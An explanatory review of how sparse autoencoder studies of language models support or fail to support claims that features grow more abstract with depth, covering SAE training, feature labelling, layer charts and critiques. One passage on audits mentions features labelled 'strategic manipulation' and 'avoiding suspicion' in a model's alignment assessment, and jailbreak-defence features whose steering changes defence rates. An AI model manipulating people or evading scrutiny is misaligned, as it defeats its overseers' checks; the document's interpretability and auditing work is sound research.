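# Checking layer-by-layer claims from sparse autoencoder studies

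## How a study gets from activations to a claim about layers

A large language model computes each next word in a series of steps called layers. A layer claim is a statement that the model's internal representations change in kind with depth, usually from individual words in the early layers to abstract concepts in the later ones. Many such claims now rest on sparse autoencoders, but the idea predates their use on language models. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, trace it to studies from 2019 onwards that found grammatical information, such as a word's part of speech, in early layers and information about meaning in later ones. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) still presents this pattern as established background.

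Recent claims about layers rest on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that break a model's activations into thousands of units that a person can inspect and name. For example, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) examined two million such units in Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, and found 540 specific to particular languages. The paper cites the distribution of these and related units across layers as support for a three-stage account, in which early layers turn words into language-independent meanings, middle layers process the meanings, and late layers turn the result back into words.

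### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model first cuts its text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and looks up a vector for each. In GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model from OpenAI, that vector has 1,600 entries. Every layer then computes a further vector at each position and adds it to the one already there. The running sum at a position is the residual stream, a description of transformers that goes back to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeSAE*, write it as

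$$h_L^{(t)} = h_0^{(t)} + \sum_{l=1}^{L} f_l\big(h_{l-1}^{(t)}\big)$$

where $h_0^{(t)}$ is the vector of token $t$ before any layer has acted, and $f_l$ is what layer $l$ adds. The notation leaves out the other positions in the text, on which $f_l$ also depends. That dependence comes from attention, the part of a layer which the Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, describes as communication between the residual streams of different tokens.

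The current token's vector remains a term in this sum at every depth, because layers add to the sum rather than overwriting it. With each layer, attention can also add more information from the preceding text.

### The sparse autoencoder

Individual neurons rarely have a single meaning. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) mentions one that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model with more things to represent than it has neurons gives them overlapping directions in the vector space. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) tried to recover those directions by training SAEs on the activations of two small models.

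An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation vector $x$ with $d$ entries into a longer vector $a$ with $m$ entries, and the decoder tries to rebuild $x$ from $a$:

$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. The SAE learns the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$. Each feature consists of an entry $a_j$, which is how strongly the feature fires at this token, and column $j$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$, which is the direction the feature adds to the reconstruction. All $m$ features together form the dictionary.

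Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert a \rVert_1$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, the sum of all activations in $a$ multiplied by a constant $\lambda$. The penalty grows with the activations, so training pushes most of them to zero. It also shrinks the ones that stay active. TopK SAEs, a later design, avoid this bias by dropping the penalty and instead keeping the $K$ largest activations at each token and setting the rest to zero. This fixes L0, the average number of active features per token, at $K$, whereas with the penalty L0 depends on $\lambda$.

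Neither term of the loss measures meaning. An SAE does well if it rebuilds the vector from few parts, whatever those parts are. The usual loss also doesn't depend on what the model goes on to predict, which is Zeng and colleagues' main objection to training an SAE on one fixed layer.

### Feature, concept and label

Discussions of SAEs can easily confuse features, concepts and labels. *Position* (Peng, Movva et al., 2026) defines a feature as a numerical value that a network computes for an input, and a concept as a qualitative characteristic that an input may or may not have, such as mentioning dogs. A feature counts as interpretable only if its values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. A feature's label is a short description, now usually written by a language model, and is effectively a guess at which concept the feature corresponds to.

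The guessed description of a feature can be accurate and still omit how much text the feature depends on, which matters for a claim about layers. *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (Lin, Sondhi and Qi, 2026) gives the example of two features whose descriptions both concern beauty. One fires on the word itself. The other fires when a passage describes a beautiful scene, which takes a stretch of text to recognise. A chart that sorted features by label alone would put both in the same column.

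### From one feature to a chart

In *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) carried out the whole procedure while studying why the middle layers of language models predict human brain activity better than the early or late ones. They recorded the residual stream at every fourth layer of GPT-2 XL and trained a separate SAE on each, with 16,384 features per layer and about 50 active at any token.

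To label a feature, the researchers gave GPT-4 the 20 tokens on which the feature fired most strongly, each with five tokens of surrounding text. The prompt asked for a description of one or two sentences and exactly one category. Feature 3847 at layer 24 fired most strongly on "dog", "house", "car", "table" and "tree". That makes it a feature for physical objects, and it was classed as semantic, the category for tokens that share a property of meaning. Feature 1205 fired on "who", "that", "which", "where" and "when" and was classed as syntactic because these words share a grammatical role. Feature 4421 fired on the word endings "-tion", "-ment", "-ness" and "-ity" and was classed as lexical because they share a surface form. The remaining categories were "prediction", for features whose activation correlates with how uncertain the model is about the next token, and "other".

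Counting the categories at each layer gives the chart.

| Layer of GPT-2 XL | Lexical | Syntactic | Semantic | Prediction | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 22% | 8% | 5% | 10% |
| 12 | 25% | 26% | 27% | 12% | 10% |
| 24 | 11% | 22% | 41% | 18% | 8% |
| 36 | 6% | 17% | 27% | 33% | 17% |
| 44 | 5% | 13% | 22% | 37% | 23% |

Guo and colleagues call this a processing gradient, with semantic content peaking in the middle of the network. Up to layer 24, the results fit the common description "from tokens to concepts" well. After that, the semantic share falls by almost half, so the description is wrong for the second half of this model.

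The numbers also depend on choices that have little to do with meaning. The shares at each layer must add up to 100%, so a change in one category shifts the others. When the researchers raised the correlation that a feature needs to count as "prediction" from 0.3 to 0.7, the semantic share at layer 24 rose from 37% to 44%. Two graduate students who checked a sample moved 11% of the features that GPT-4 had called semantic into other categories. That is respectable agreement, but the examples showed only five tokens of context, so a feature that tracks a topic from the previous paragraph will look like a feature for whatever words were nearby when it peaked.

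Other studies give the labelling model different evidence. Peng and colleagues describe contrasting texts on which the feature is high with texts on which it is low. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) describes labels made from the strongest activations and the tokens the feature makes more or less likely to come next. Even with this fuller evidence, one of the paper's own cases had a doubtful label. The label described first-person verbs about the passage of time, but the strongest activations looked more like verbs that go with parts of the body.

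### Five statements that one chart can seem to support

Readers, and sometimes authors, take a chart like this for evidence of up to five different things:

1. Labels in later layers sound more abstract.
2. Later features respond to more varied tokens.
3. Later features depend on more context.
4. Training produced the trend.
5. The model uses these features as their labels describe.

The chart is direct evidence about the labels. Each later statement on the list needs its own measurement, because no statement guarantees the one after it.

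A feature that fires on one word can have an abstract-sounding label. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) lists a layer-10 feature labeled "the word 'thought' followed by a number, indicating contemplation or consideration". Someone sorting features by label could well classify this one as abstract because the label mentions contemplation, even though it also ties the feature to the word "thought".

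A feature can fire on different tokens without depending on context. The feature for word endings fires on at least four different tokens, but if its label is right, a fixed list of endings would reproduce it without any of the surrounding text. The same may be true of the feature for physical objects, even if that is a semantic category. Conversely, a feature that fires on only one token can depend on context. Cunningham and colleagues found several features that fire only on apostrophes, including one for the apostrophe in "we'll" and similar forms and another for the one in "don't" or "won't".

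Lin and colleagues measured how widely the influence on each feature is spread over the preceding text in Gemma-2-2B, a 26-layer model from Google. The average rose until roughly layers 13 to 16 and then levelled off. When they applied the same measure to the residual stream without an SAE, it followed broadly the same curve. They call the trend "suggestive, although not conclusive" evidence that later layers process more contextual and semantic information. Even if later features do depend on more context, training may not be the cause. Attention mixes positions at every layer, even in a transformer with random weights, so some growth with depth might appear before the model has learned anything. Testing whether training is responsible requires a comparison with an untrained model.

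Finally, a feature may do something other than what its label implies, or do very little. Lin and colleagues consider a feature that reliably makes a reasoning model recheck its work when a researcher turns it up. The feature might represent the detection of uncertainty, or it might just raise the probability of the token "Wait", after which the model tends to reconsider. The model's behaviour would look the same in both cases. Arad and colleagues add that the features that best track something in the input are often not the ones that best control the output, so a label written from the input may have little to do with what the feature does downstream.

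### What "abstract" does not mean

Much of the confusion comes from the word "abstract", which is often used for three other properties. Here, a feature is abstract if it fires on a meaning across different wordings and does not fire when the typical words appear without that meaning. Peng and colleagues reproduce a candidate, a Byzantine Empire feature that fires on English text about Constantinople and on French and Spanish phrases for the Eastern Empire and its emperor. This meets the first condition, but testing the second would require texts that contain the words without the subject. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) compares the features active on an English sentence with those active on a Russian paraphrase, layer by layer in Gemma-3-27B. The overlap drops in the first layer or two, rises to a peak in the lower-middle layers, and then declines.

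A feature can depend on context without being abstract. Cunningham and colleagues describe a layer 5 feature that fires on tokens inside parentheses and helps the model predict the closing parenthesis. The feature depends on information from earlier in the text, possibly many tokens back, but it tracks punctuation.

Rare features can be concrete. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* lists a layer 0 feature for the basketball player Carmelo Anthony. A name is probably enough to activate this feature, so its specialised label need not indicate advanced knowledge.

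Features that are hard to describe cause more trouble, because a labelling model that finds no pattern tends to write a general label. Cunningham and colleagues scored each label by the correlation between the feature's real activations and those a language model predicted from the label. Among the first five features they list from layer 1 of their model, the most abstract-sounding label, "actions performed by a subject or object", scored −0.11, while the label for words beginning with "w" scored 0.55. The difficulty also varies with depth. *SAEExplainer* (2026) tested explanations at five depths of Gemma-2-9B and found that they were best 30% of the way through the network and dipped at 50%. If vague labels are more common at certain depths, they can change the shape of a layer chart without any change in what the features respond to.

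### Why auditors have a stake in this

Developers have begun to consult SAE features when they examine a model before release. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists them among the practical tools the company tried for investigating the model's behaviour in its alignment assessment. *White-Box Interpretability*, a web summary of the methods Anthropic applied to its later model Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the SAE sat about two thirds of the way through the network and that its features had labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". An auditor who believes that features at that depth are abstract will be inclined to read "strategic manipulation" as a sign of what the model is doing. But if the feature is token-level, it may only show that the text contains words about manipulation, as a news story or novel might.

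Lin and colleagues found a case where this type of mistake would be easy to make. They re-examined 25 features that an earlier method had picked out for defending a model against jailbreaks, which are prompts that wrap a harmful request in harmless-looking text. They found that 21 of the 25 fired almost exclusively at the first position of the unwrapped prompt, whatever came after it. Steering with those 21 (changing their activations while the model ran) raised the model's rate of successful defence against a new kind of attack from 51% to 91%. The other four responded to content, and steering with them left the rate at 50%. Steering with a random direction of the same size as the 21 combined brought it to 63%. An auditor might naturally explain the defence by the model's recognition of harmful requests, but that explanation would be wrong for most of the features involved.

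## The case that features grow more abstract with depth

Each layer of a deep network can use only what earlier layers have computed, so a feature for sarcasm has to come after the features for the words and phrases that convey it. Those who argue that features grow more abstract with depth therefore expect a model to identify the words in a passage first, then work out how they relate, and only then represent what the passage is about. SAE studies of quite different models report this order, and a longer line of research found something similar without SAEs.

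### Counting what makes a feature fire

The clearest numbers come from a model of hospital records. In *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026) studied FlatASCEND, a small transformer that predicts the next event in a patient's history. Each event is a single token, such as a diagnosis of sepsis, a prescription for metformin or a high result on a particular blood test. They trained a separate TopK SAE at each of ten points, from the input (layer 0) to the final output (layer 9), with 3,072 features per SAE and 16 active at each token. They did this for two collections of records, one outpatient (INSPECT) and one from intensive care (MIMIC-IV).

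They measured complexity by counting how many token types each feature fires on and checking how its activations divide among broad categories such as laboratory results, medications and diagnoses. This count needs no labels, and nobody has to pick out interesting features first. The results on INSPECT were as follows.

| Measure | Layer 0 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Features that fire on one token type | 45.7% | 0.5% |
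| Mean token types per feature | 2.9 | 29.9 |
| Features that stay within one category | 85.3% | 4.4% |
| Category entropy (nats) | 0.06 | 0.43 |

Category entropy is

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the share of a feature's activations that falls in category $c$. It is zero if they all fall in one category. A feature that splits its activations 99 to 1 between two categories has an entropy of about 0.06 nats, and one that splits them 85 to 15 has about 0.42. The rise is large in proportion, but most layer 6 features still belong mainly to one category. Sainsbury and colleagues report that 92.2% of them draw more than half of their activations from a single one.

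Some layer 6 features look like clinical concepts. One fires on benzodiazepines, opioids and propofol, which intensive care units combine to sedate patients on ventilators. Another fires on high troponin (a sign of heart damage), a high white cell count and electrolyte replacement. No single token stands for either situation, so these are good candidates for abstract features. But the researchers picked them as illustrations, and they also describe a layer 6 feature tied to a single laboratory value, normal sodium.

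The averages are harder to interpret. INSPECT's vocabulary has only 220 token types, so a feature that fires on 30 of them responds to about a seventh of the vocabulary. Such a feature might track one condition that occurs in many kinds of event, or it might combine several unrelated things.

The depth comparison also has no randomized-model control, which would repeat the analysis on a model with the same architecture and random weights. The researchers used random sets of features only in a separate experiment, where they suppressed features for high results on a blood-clotting test and compared the effect with that of suppressing the same number of random features. In all four versions, the effect fell within the range for random features. That experiment tests whether the model uses these features, so it can't show whether training produced the trend with depth.

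Two layers are also too few to establish a progression. Sainsbury and colleagues single out layer 6 because the INSPECT SAE reconstructs activations worst there. It explains 84.8% of their variance at layer 6, compared with 100% at layer 0 and 86.0% at layer 9. They describe the same U-shape in MIMIC-IV, but their figures for that dataset keep falling after layer 6, from 89.5% to 88.4%. When they retrained the INSPECT SAEs with different random seeds, only 21% of the layer 6 features reappeared, compared with 42% at layer 0. The averages may be more stable than the individual features, but the sedation feature might not reappear if the SAE were retrained.

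### Labels read layer by layer

Token counts don't show what a feature is about, so studies of language usually rely on labels. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* makes one of the most explicit statements of the case. It reports "hierarchical processing of linguistic information" in all fifteen languages it examined.

The SAEs used in the study cover the output of the feed-forward block in each of the model's 16 layers. This output is only part of what each layer adds to the residual stream, because attention also adds to it.

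The authors counted a feature as specific to a language if it fired on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of the texts in that language, and less than half as often in any other language. GPT-4.1 then labeled the 540 features that passed, using each feature's 40 strongest examples with 32 tokens of surrounding text, and the authors summarised the labels by layer.

The English features at layers 0 and 2 concern punctuation, function words, pieces of words and common short phrases. Those at layers 4 and 8 concern longer phrases and clauses that express actions, states or relationships. Those at layer 15, the last, concern lists, dialogue and differences between formal and conversational style. The paper also traces one sentence about a songwriter through the network. Features in layers 0 to 2 fired on words and phrases such as "has", "the" and "as well as", a layer 4 feature fired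 on multi-word segments, and features in layer 15 fired across almost the whole sentence.

The selection rule shaped this vivid picture of the trend. A feature that fires in nearly every English text can't be about songwriters or any other particular subject. It can only represent something English texts have in common, which at layer 15 may well be style. A feature that simply detects English would probably fire across whole sentences too. The 540 features are therefore a poor guide to the other two million.

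The summary has the same bias. According to the paper, many concepts from earlier layers persist in later ones, and the summary concentrates on what is distinctive about the deeper layers. A summary written this way would show growing abstraction even if most late features still concerned suffixes. The description of layers 13 to 15 for Russian still emphasises word forms, and the label of the English feature for formal writing mentions numbers, dates, conjunctions, prepositions and punctuation, much of which a list of tokens could capture.

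Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, extend the case to images. They trained SAEs on the residual stream at layers 5, 10, 15 and 20 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an Alibaba model that takes both images and text. Their main aim was to make each feature cover a coherent region of an image, but they also compared what the features at each layer represent.

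For each feature, they collected images and captions that activate it strongly and masked everything except the parts on which it fires. A vision-language model described the visible image regions, and a larger language model summarised what each feature's examples have in common. Software then reduced the words of these summaries to their base forms, grouped related words into topics and drew the topics as word clouds. The researchers highlight these words:

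| Layer | From images | From text |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | fluffy, vehicle | assistant, helpful |
| 10 | airport, stadium | competitive, intensity |
| 15 | beak, torso, gothic, ornate | product, brand, athlete, child |
| 20 | foot, head, mesh | theme, betrayal, biblical |

Liao and colleagues read this as a shift from concrete perceptual cues to structured, symbolic meaning. The last row of the text column fits that reading, since betrayal is more abstract than a child or a product. But "helpful" at layer 5 is no more concrete than "athlete" at layer 15, and the image column ends with feet and heads, which are hardly more abstract than airports. The words "assistant" and "helpful" may not reflect a stage of processing, because Qwen's default instructions describe the model as a helpful assistant. The clouds come without a count of abstract features at each layer or a baseline from an untrained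 model, so the reader has to judge the trend from a few words per layer.

### Evidence without sparse autoencoders

Layer-by-layer claims that predate SAEs rest mostly on probing. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property, such as a word's part of speech, from the activations of one layer. If its predictions are most accurate at layer 4, the information is easiest to read there. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) cites Tenney and colleagues' 2019 study of Google's BERT model among the works that found surface features in lower layers and abstract semantics in higher ones.

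In 2024, Lad and colleagues proposed a more detailed account with four stages of inference, which *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) compares with the stages it finds in models of tabular data. In this account, a language model first joins pieces of words, then builds features that depend on context, then converts them into candidates for the next token, and finally discards features it no longer needs and settles the output probabilities. The sequence moves from tokens towards meanings only in its early part and then returns to tokens, which agrees with Guo and colleagues' finding that semantic features become less common in the second half of GPT-2 XL.

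Newer work still describes an order, but a less tidy one. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a systematic review, compared the layers at which 56 probing studies best recovered syntactic information. It favours a gradual, overlapping change with depth over a strict pipeline of separate modules. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) partly separated syntax from semantics using only linear methods, but says it is an open question what kind of linguistic processing deep layers perform.

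*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) looked instead at which next tokens rank highest at each layer. In early layers these are mostly common tokens, which the authors interpret as statistical guesses made with too little context. Later layers replace them with tokens that fit the text. Predicting function words takes fewer layers than predicting content words, recalling facts or reasoning. These results support the view that later layers integrate more context, but they concern the model's predictions and don't show what its features represent.

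*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the results hardest to reconcile with a steady rise in abstraction. It tested the representations at each layer on MTEB, a collection of benchmark tasks for text embeddings. In every model, performance on classification, retrieval and judging whether two texts are similar in meaning rose from the early to the middle layers, fell, then recovered near the top. Clustering improved unevenly with depth, and reranking search results hardly changed. Information about the words themselves was hardest to recover across a broad middle region, but the semantic tasks showed no compensating gain there.

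A representation can become less tied to the word it came from without gaining much meaning, and it is hard to distinguish that from a real gain in meaning by counting token types. FlatASCEND's features may fire on more token types at layer 6 because they track clinical states, or because each token's identity has become harder to separate from the other information in the representation.

### When agreement between methods counts

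*Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* (2026) notes that some studies of layers analyse what a probe can predict, while others analyse the similarity between two layers, a block of layers or the geometry of the activations. A flaw in SAE training can't explain a trend that probes also find, so agreement between SAEs and probes is some evidence that the trend is real. That evidence is weaker if both methods could be wrong for the same reason.

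Let $H$ be the hypothesis that later layers represent more abstract meanings, and let $R_1$ and $R_2$ be results from two methods that both show a rising trend. Then

$$\frac{P(H \mid R_1, R_2)}{P(\neg H \mid R_1, R_2)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} \cdot \frac{P(R_1 \mid H)}{P(R_1 \mid \neg H)} \cdot \frac{P(R_2 \mid H, R_1)}{P(R_2 \mid \neg H, R_1)}$$

Suppose each method is three times as likely to show the trend if $H$ is true as if it is false. If their errors are independent, the two results together multiply the odds of $H$ by nine. But suppose a single confound would produce the trend in both when $H$ is false. Once we have seen $R_1$, we would expect $R_2$ whether or not $H$ is true, so the last factor is close to one and the second study adds almost no evidence for $H$.

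Context is one obvious possible confound of this kind. A probe can often predict a word's part of speech from the word alone, but to identify who did what to whom, it needs information about other words. It will do better on the second task in later layers simply because attention has brought in that information by then. SAE features can depend on more of the text in later layers for the same reason. Both methods would therefore show a trend with depth even in a model that gathers context without forming any abstract features.

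The paper on language-specific features contains a smaller example. It reports that these features are distributed over layers much like language-specific neurons, which were located without an SAE, so the SAEs probably didn't create the pattern. However, the paper found both kinds of unit in the same feed-forward blocks, using closely related statistics based on how unevenly a unit fires across languages. If that kind of statistic favours late layers for some reason unrelated to language, both results would be misleading.

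Agreement between methods is more informative when they respond differently to context. For instance, a paraphrase test changes the words but keeps the meaning. Comparing token entropy in trained and random models tests the effect of learning while the architecture stays the same. A trend that appeared in probes and also passed both tests would be much harder to attribute to context alone.

### What the architecture makes likely

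Some difference between the first layers and the rest follows from how transformers work. Before any attention has acted, the vector at position $t$ depends only on the token $x_t$ and, in some models, on its position. Leaving position aside, the activation of any feature at that point is

$$a_j^{(t)} = g_j(x_t)$$

for some function $g_j$. Every feature there is token-level, whatever the model has learned. After attention has acted, the vector can depend on all the tokens from $x_1$ to $x_t$, so the same word can have different vectors in different texts and a feature can respond to some of them and not others.

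The clinical study shows how much this matters at layer 0. FlatASCEND's position information enters through attention, not through the input vectors. Unless the model also adds timing data to its input, the INSPECT SAE at layer 0 had at most 220 different vectors to reconstruct and 3,072 features to do it with. It should therefore reconstruct them almost perfectly, and many of its features should fire on a single token type. These figures describe the vocabulary more than what the model does with it.

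In language models, too, much of the change seems to happen in one step. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for features dominated by one complete word. The word had to account for at least 60% of a feature's 20 strongest activations, and the strongest activation had to be well above the next. They found 364 such features in GPT-2 Small, 91% of them in layer 0. They also matched features between adjacent layers by direction. In GPT-2 Small, 86.8% of layer 0 features had no close counterpart in layer 1, but only 16.0% of layer 1 features had none in layer 2. In Gemma-2-2B, the unmatched share fell from 82.8% to 51.9%, and then to below 5% in later layers. Cho and colleagues connect the break with the point where attention starts moving information between positions.

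In Gemma-2-2B, single-token features are spread over more of the network, so the concentration in layer 0 is not universal. In LlamaScope, a set of SAEs for two 8-billion-parameter models, the same test found almost none at any depth. Cho and colleagues attribute this to a conversion that altered the activations. When they searched LlamaScope by the features' directions instead, they found 2,872 across 32 layers. A count of token-level features can therefore depend heavily on the SAE family and the detection method.

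Even where context enters early, its first use can be as simple as joining the pieces of a word. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) examined how twelve models handle words that the tokenizer has split. In layer 1, a few attention heads carry a weak signal from the preceding piece to the last one, and the feed-forward block combines it with the last piece's own vector. This happens mainly in the first 6% to 30% of layers, and the depth depends on how the model encodes position rather than on its size. A feature that fires on the completed word depends on earlier tokens but is still a feature for one word.

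The architecture therefore implies a break near the input and makes some growth in context dependence likely after it. It does not imply that features will follow a meaning across different wordings, since positions mix even in an untrained model, or that any trend will continue to the last layer. That layer has to produce a score for every possible next token, so training may push the model back towards representing particular words. The language-specific features seem to follow this pattern. In that study, features in shallow layers tended to promote generic or mixed-language tokens, while those in deeper layers increasingly promoted tokens of one language. A late feature can therefore respond to a wide range of text and still push the model towards a narrow set of words.

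The choice of starting layer matters a great deal in a layer chart. The tenfold rise in the clinical study starts at layer 0, where the features were almost bound to be token detectors. The rise from layer 1 to layer 6 would be better evidence of what the model learned to do with depth, but Sainsbury and colleagues report token types per feature only for the two endpoints.

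## The case for doubt, and the case for using features only as hypotheses

The architecture alone makes features at layer 0 token-level, so a claim about layers has to rest on what SAEs find deeper in the network. Some researchers doubt that SAEs are suited to finding abstraction there. They argue that an SAE tends to learn features for common words and phrases at every depth, because such features are an easy way to lower its training loss. Others accept that SAEs find interesting concepts, but would treat each one as a hypothesis until another method confirms it.

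### Why common tokens get their own features

An SAE's loss is averaged over all the tokens in its training text, so a pattern counts in proportion to how often it occurs. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, argue that this leads SAEs to memorise common words and short phrases. Their argument requires activations to depend mostly on the last few tokens, since otherwise a repeated phrase wouldn't produce a repeated pattern. They checked this in GPT-2 Small by keeping only the last few tokens and comparing the activations with the originals. Three tokens were generally enough for a good match throughout the network.

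Dooms and Wilhelm passed each token in the vocabulary through the model with only the marker that opens a text before it. A feature that fires in this test can fire without context. They ran the test on layer 8 of the model's 12 layers, using an SAE from a public set by Joseph Bloom, and found that 76% of the features fired on at least one token. They estimate that 35% to 45% of the features in SAEs like this one mainly reconstruct common single tokens, and that almost 70% reconstruct common pairs.

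The 76% figure probably overstates the problem, because a feature that fires on a lone token may respond to something else in ordinary text. The researchers used the test to predict which tokens activate each of these features. The top token was right for 39% of the features, and at least one token was right for 66%. The result also depends on dictionary size. In larger dictionaries, each feature responded to fewer tokens, so a study that used SAEs of different sizes at different layers could find a trend that has nothing to do with depth.

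### What remains after removing the tokens

Dooms and Wilhelm's remedy is to give the SAE a table with one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The reconstruction becomes

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}} + c_t$$

where $c_t$ is the table's vector for the current token $t$. Training starts from the activation that the token produces by itself and then adjusts it. The encoder works as before, but the features no longer have to reconstruct what the token alone predicts.

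At layer 8, these tokenized SAEs matched the reconstruction quality of ordinary ones with about 25% fewer active features. The share of features that any single token could strongly activate fell below 5%. The researchers also scored the complexity of 20 features from each SAE, from 1 for single tokens to 5 for deep semantics, without knowing which SAE the features came from. The average rose from 1.7 to 3.0 for TopK SAEs and from 1.1 to 2.9 for SAEs with the usual sparsity penalty. They call these scores preliminary because the samples are small.

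A score of 3 is still well short of deep semantics. Dooms and Wilhelm list the first 25 features of the tokenized TopK SAE, and only one, for movie storylines, follows a theme through a text. Most of the others fire on short patterns, such as the second piece of a word, "shown that" and "found that", or a number followed by a unit of measurement. One fires only when the current token has appeared earlier in the text, which makes it context-dependent but not abstract. A feature they picked by hand is a better candidate for abstraction. It fires on words for injury, erosion, seizures and other hazards.

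Removing single tokens therefore mostly uncovered short phrases. This supports the sceptics, at least for one layer of GPT-2 Small. But GPT-2 Small is very small by current standards and may have few abstract representations to find. The researchers also tried the table at three layers of Pythia 1.4B, where it improved the model's predictions from the reconstructed activations, but they didn't classify the features there.

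### Training features to persist

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2026) make a similar criticism in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*. They find that SAE features are often tied to particular tokens and capture superficial patterns, such as "the phrase 'The' at the start of sentences" in a public SAE for Gemma-2-2B. They think language models probably have deeper semantic structure that SAEs miss because standard training treats each token as an independent example.

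Their remedy relies on the assumption that the meaning of a text changes slowly, while its grammar changes from word to word. They set aside 20% of the features as high-level and train these to reconstruct the activation by themselves. The full dictionary also has to reconstruct it, which leaves the other 80% to supply the missing detail. A further loss term then encourages the high-level features to persist. If $z_t^{(i)}$ contains their activations at token $t$ of text $i$, and $s$ measures how similar two such vectors are, half of the term is

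$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp s\big(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(i)}\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp s\big(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(j)}\big)}$$

where $N$ is the number of texts in a training batch. The other half is the same with the roles of the two tokens exchanged. The loss is low if the high-level features at one token resemble those at the token before it and differ from those in other texts. Without the comparison to other texts, the SAE could lower the loss by giving these features the same values everywhere.

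Bhalla and colleagues trained Temporal SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 8 of Pythia-160M. They then trained probes on the features to predict three things about tokens from exam questions: the subject of the question, which question the token came from, and the token's part of speech. The Temporal SAEs did significantly better than two other recent designs on the first two tasks, with little or no loss on the third. In Gemma, the Temporal SAEs explained 75% of the variance in the activations, compared with 75% and 76% for the other designs. All three designs had an auto-interpretation score of 0.83, so that score did not reflect the difference in what their features represent.

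These results suggest that the choice of training objective accounts for some of the missing semantic content. However, a feature can persist without being abstract. Some of the most active features in the researchers' examples have labels like "formal language" and "numbers and years", which describe the style or surface of a passage. In one variant, the researchers compared each token with a random earlier token instead of the one just before it. Accuracy at identifying the question rose by 0.11, but accuracy at identifying its subject fell by 0.02. Training for longer persistence thus made the features more useful for identifying a particular text, but not its subject.

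### A theorem about stable cues

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, describe a bias that would exist even if every pattern were equally common. They consider texts in which a model reasons step by step. Such texts often share a cue, such as the word "wait", while the reasoning itself varies a great deal in wording and structure. Their simplified model of an activation is

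$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

where $v_1$ is the direction of the cue and $a$ is its strength. The vector $g$ represents the variation between one piece of reasoning and another. It spreads over $k-1$ further directions, all perpendicular to $v_1$ and to each other, and its entry in each direction is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $1/(k-1)$. The expected squared length of $b\,g$ is $b^2$ whatever the value of $k$, so the more directions there are, the less of the variation lies in each.

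Ma and colleagues then give the SAE a perfect dictionary, with one feature for each of the $k$ directions, which form the columns of $W$. The feature activations $z$ are those that minimise

$$\lVert h - Wz \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

Because the directions are perpendicular, the solution treats each one separately. If $h$ has size $x$ along a direction, the best activation for that feature is

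$$z = \mathrm{sign}(x)\,\max\big(|x| - \lambda/2,\; 0\big)$$

The penalty therefore shortens every component by $\lambda/2$ and removes any that are smaller than that. The cue keeps a strength of $a - \lambda/2$, provided $a$ is large enough. The variation has a typical size of only $b/\sqrt{k-1}$ in each direction, so as $k$ grows, most of it falls below the threshold. The theorem limits how much can survive:

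$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert z_{2:k} \rVert_2^2 \;\le\; b^2\,\frac{2\,\phi(u)}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

Here $z_{2:k}$ contains the activations of all features except the cue's, $u$ is the threshold divided by the typical size of a component, and $\phi$ is the standard normal density, which shrinks in proportion to $e^{-u^2/2}$. Since $u^2$ is proportional to $k-1$, the surviving part of the variation shrinks exponentially with the number of directions.

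For example, let $a = b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$. The cue and the variation then have the same expected squared length, and the threshold is 0.25. The cue keeps a strength of 0.75, which is 56% of its squared length. The share of the variation that survives depends on how many directions it occupies:

| Directions ($k-1$) | Typical size in each | Theorem's upper limit on the surviving share | Exact surviving share |
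|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | no useful limit (above 100%) | 42% |
| 25 | 0.20 | 29% | 8.5% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 1.4% | 0.24% |

With 100 directions, the SAE keeps more than half of the cue and almost none of the variation.

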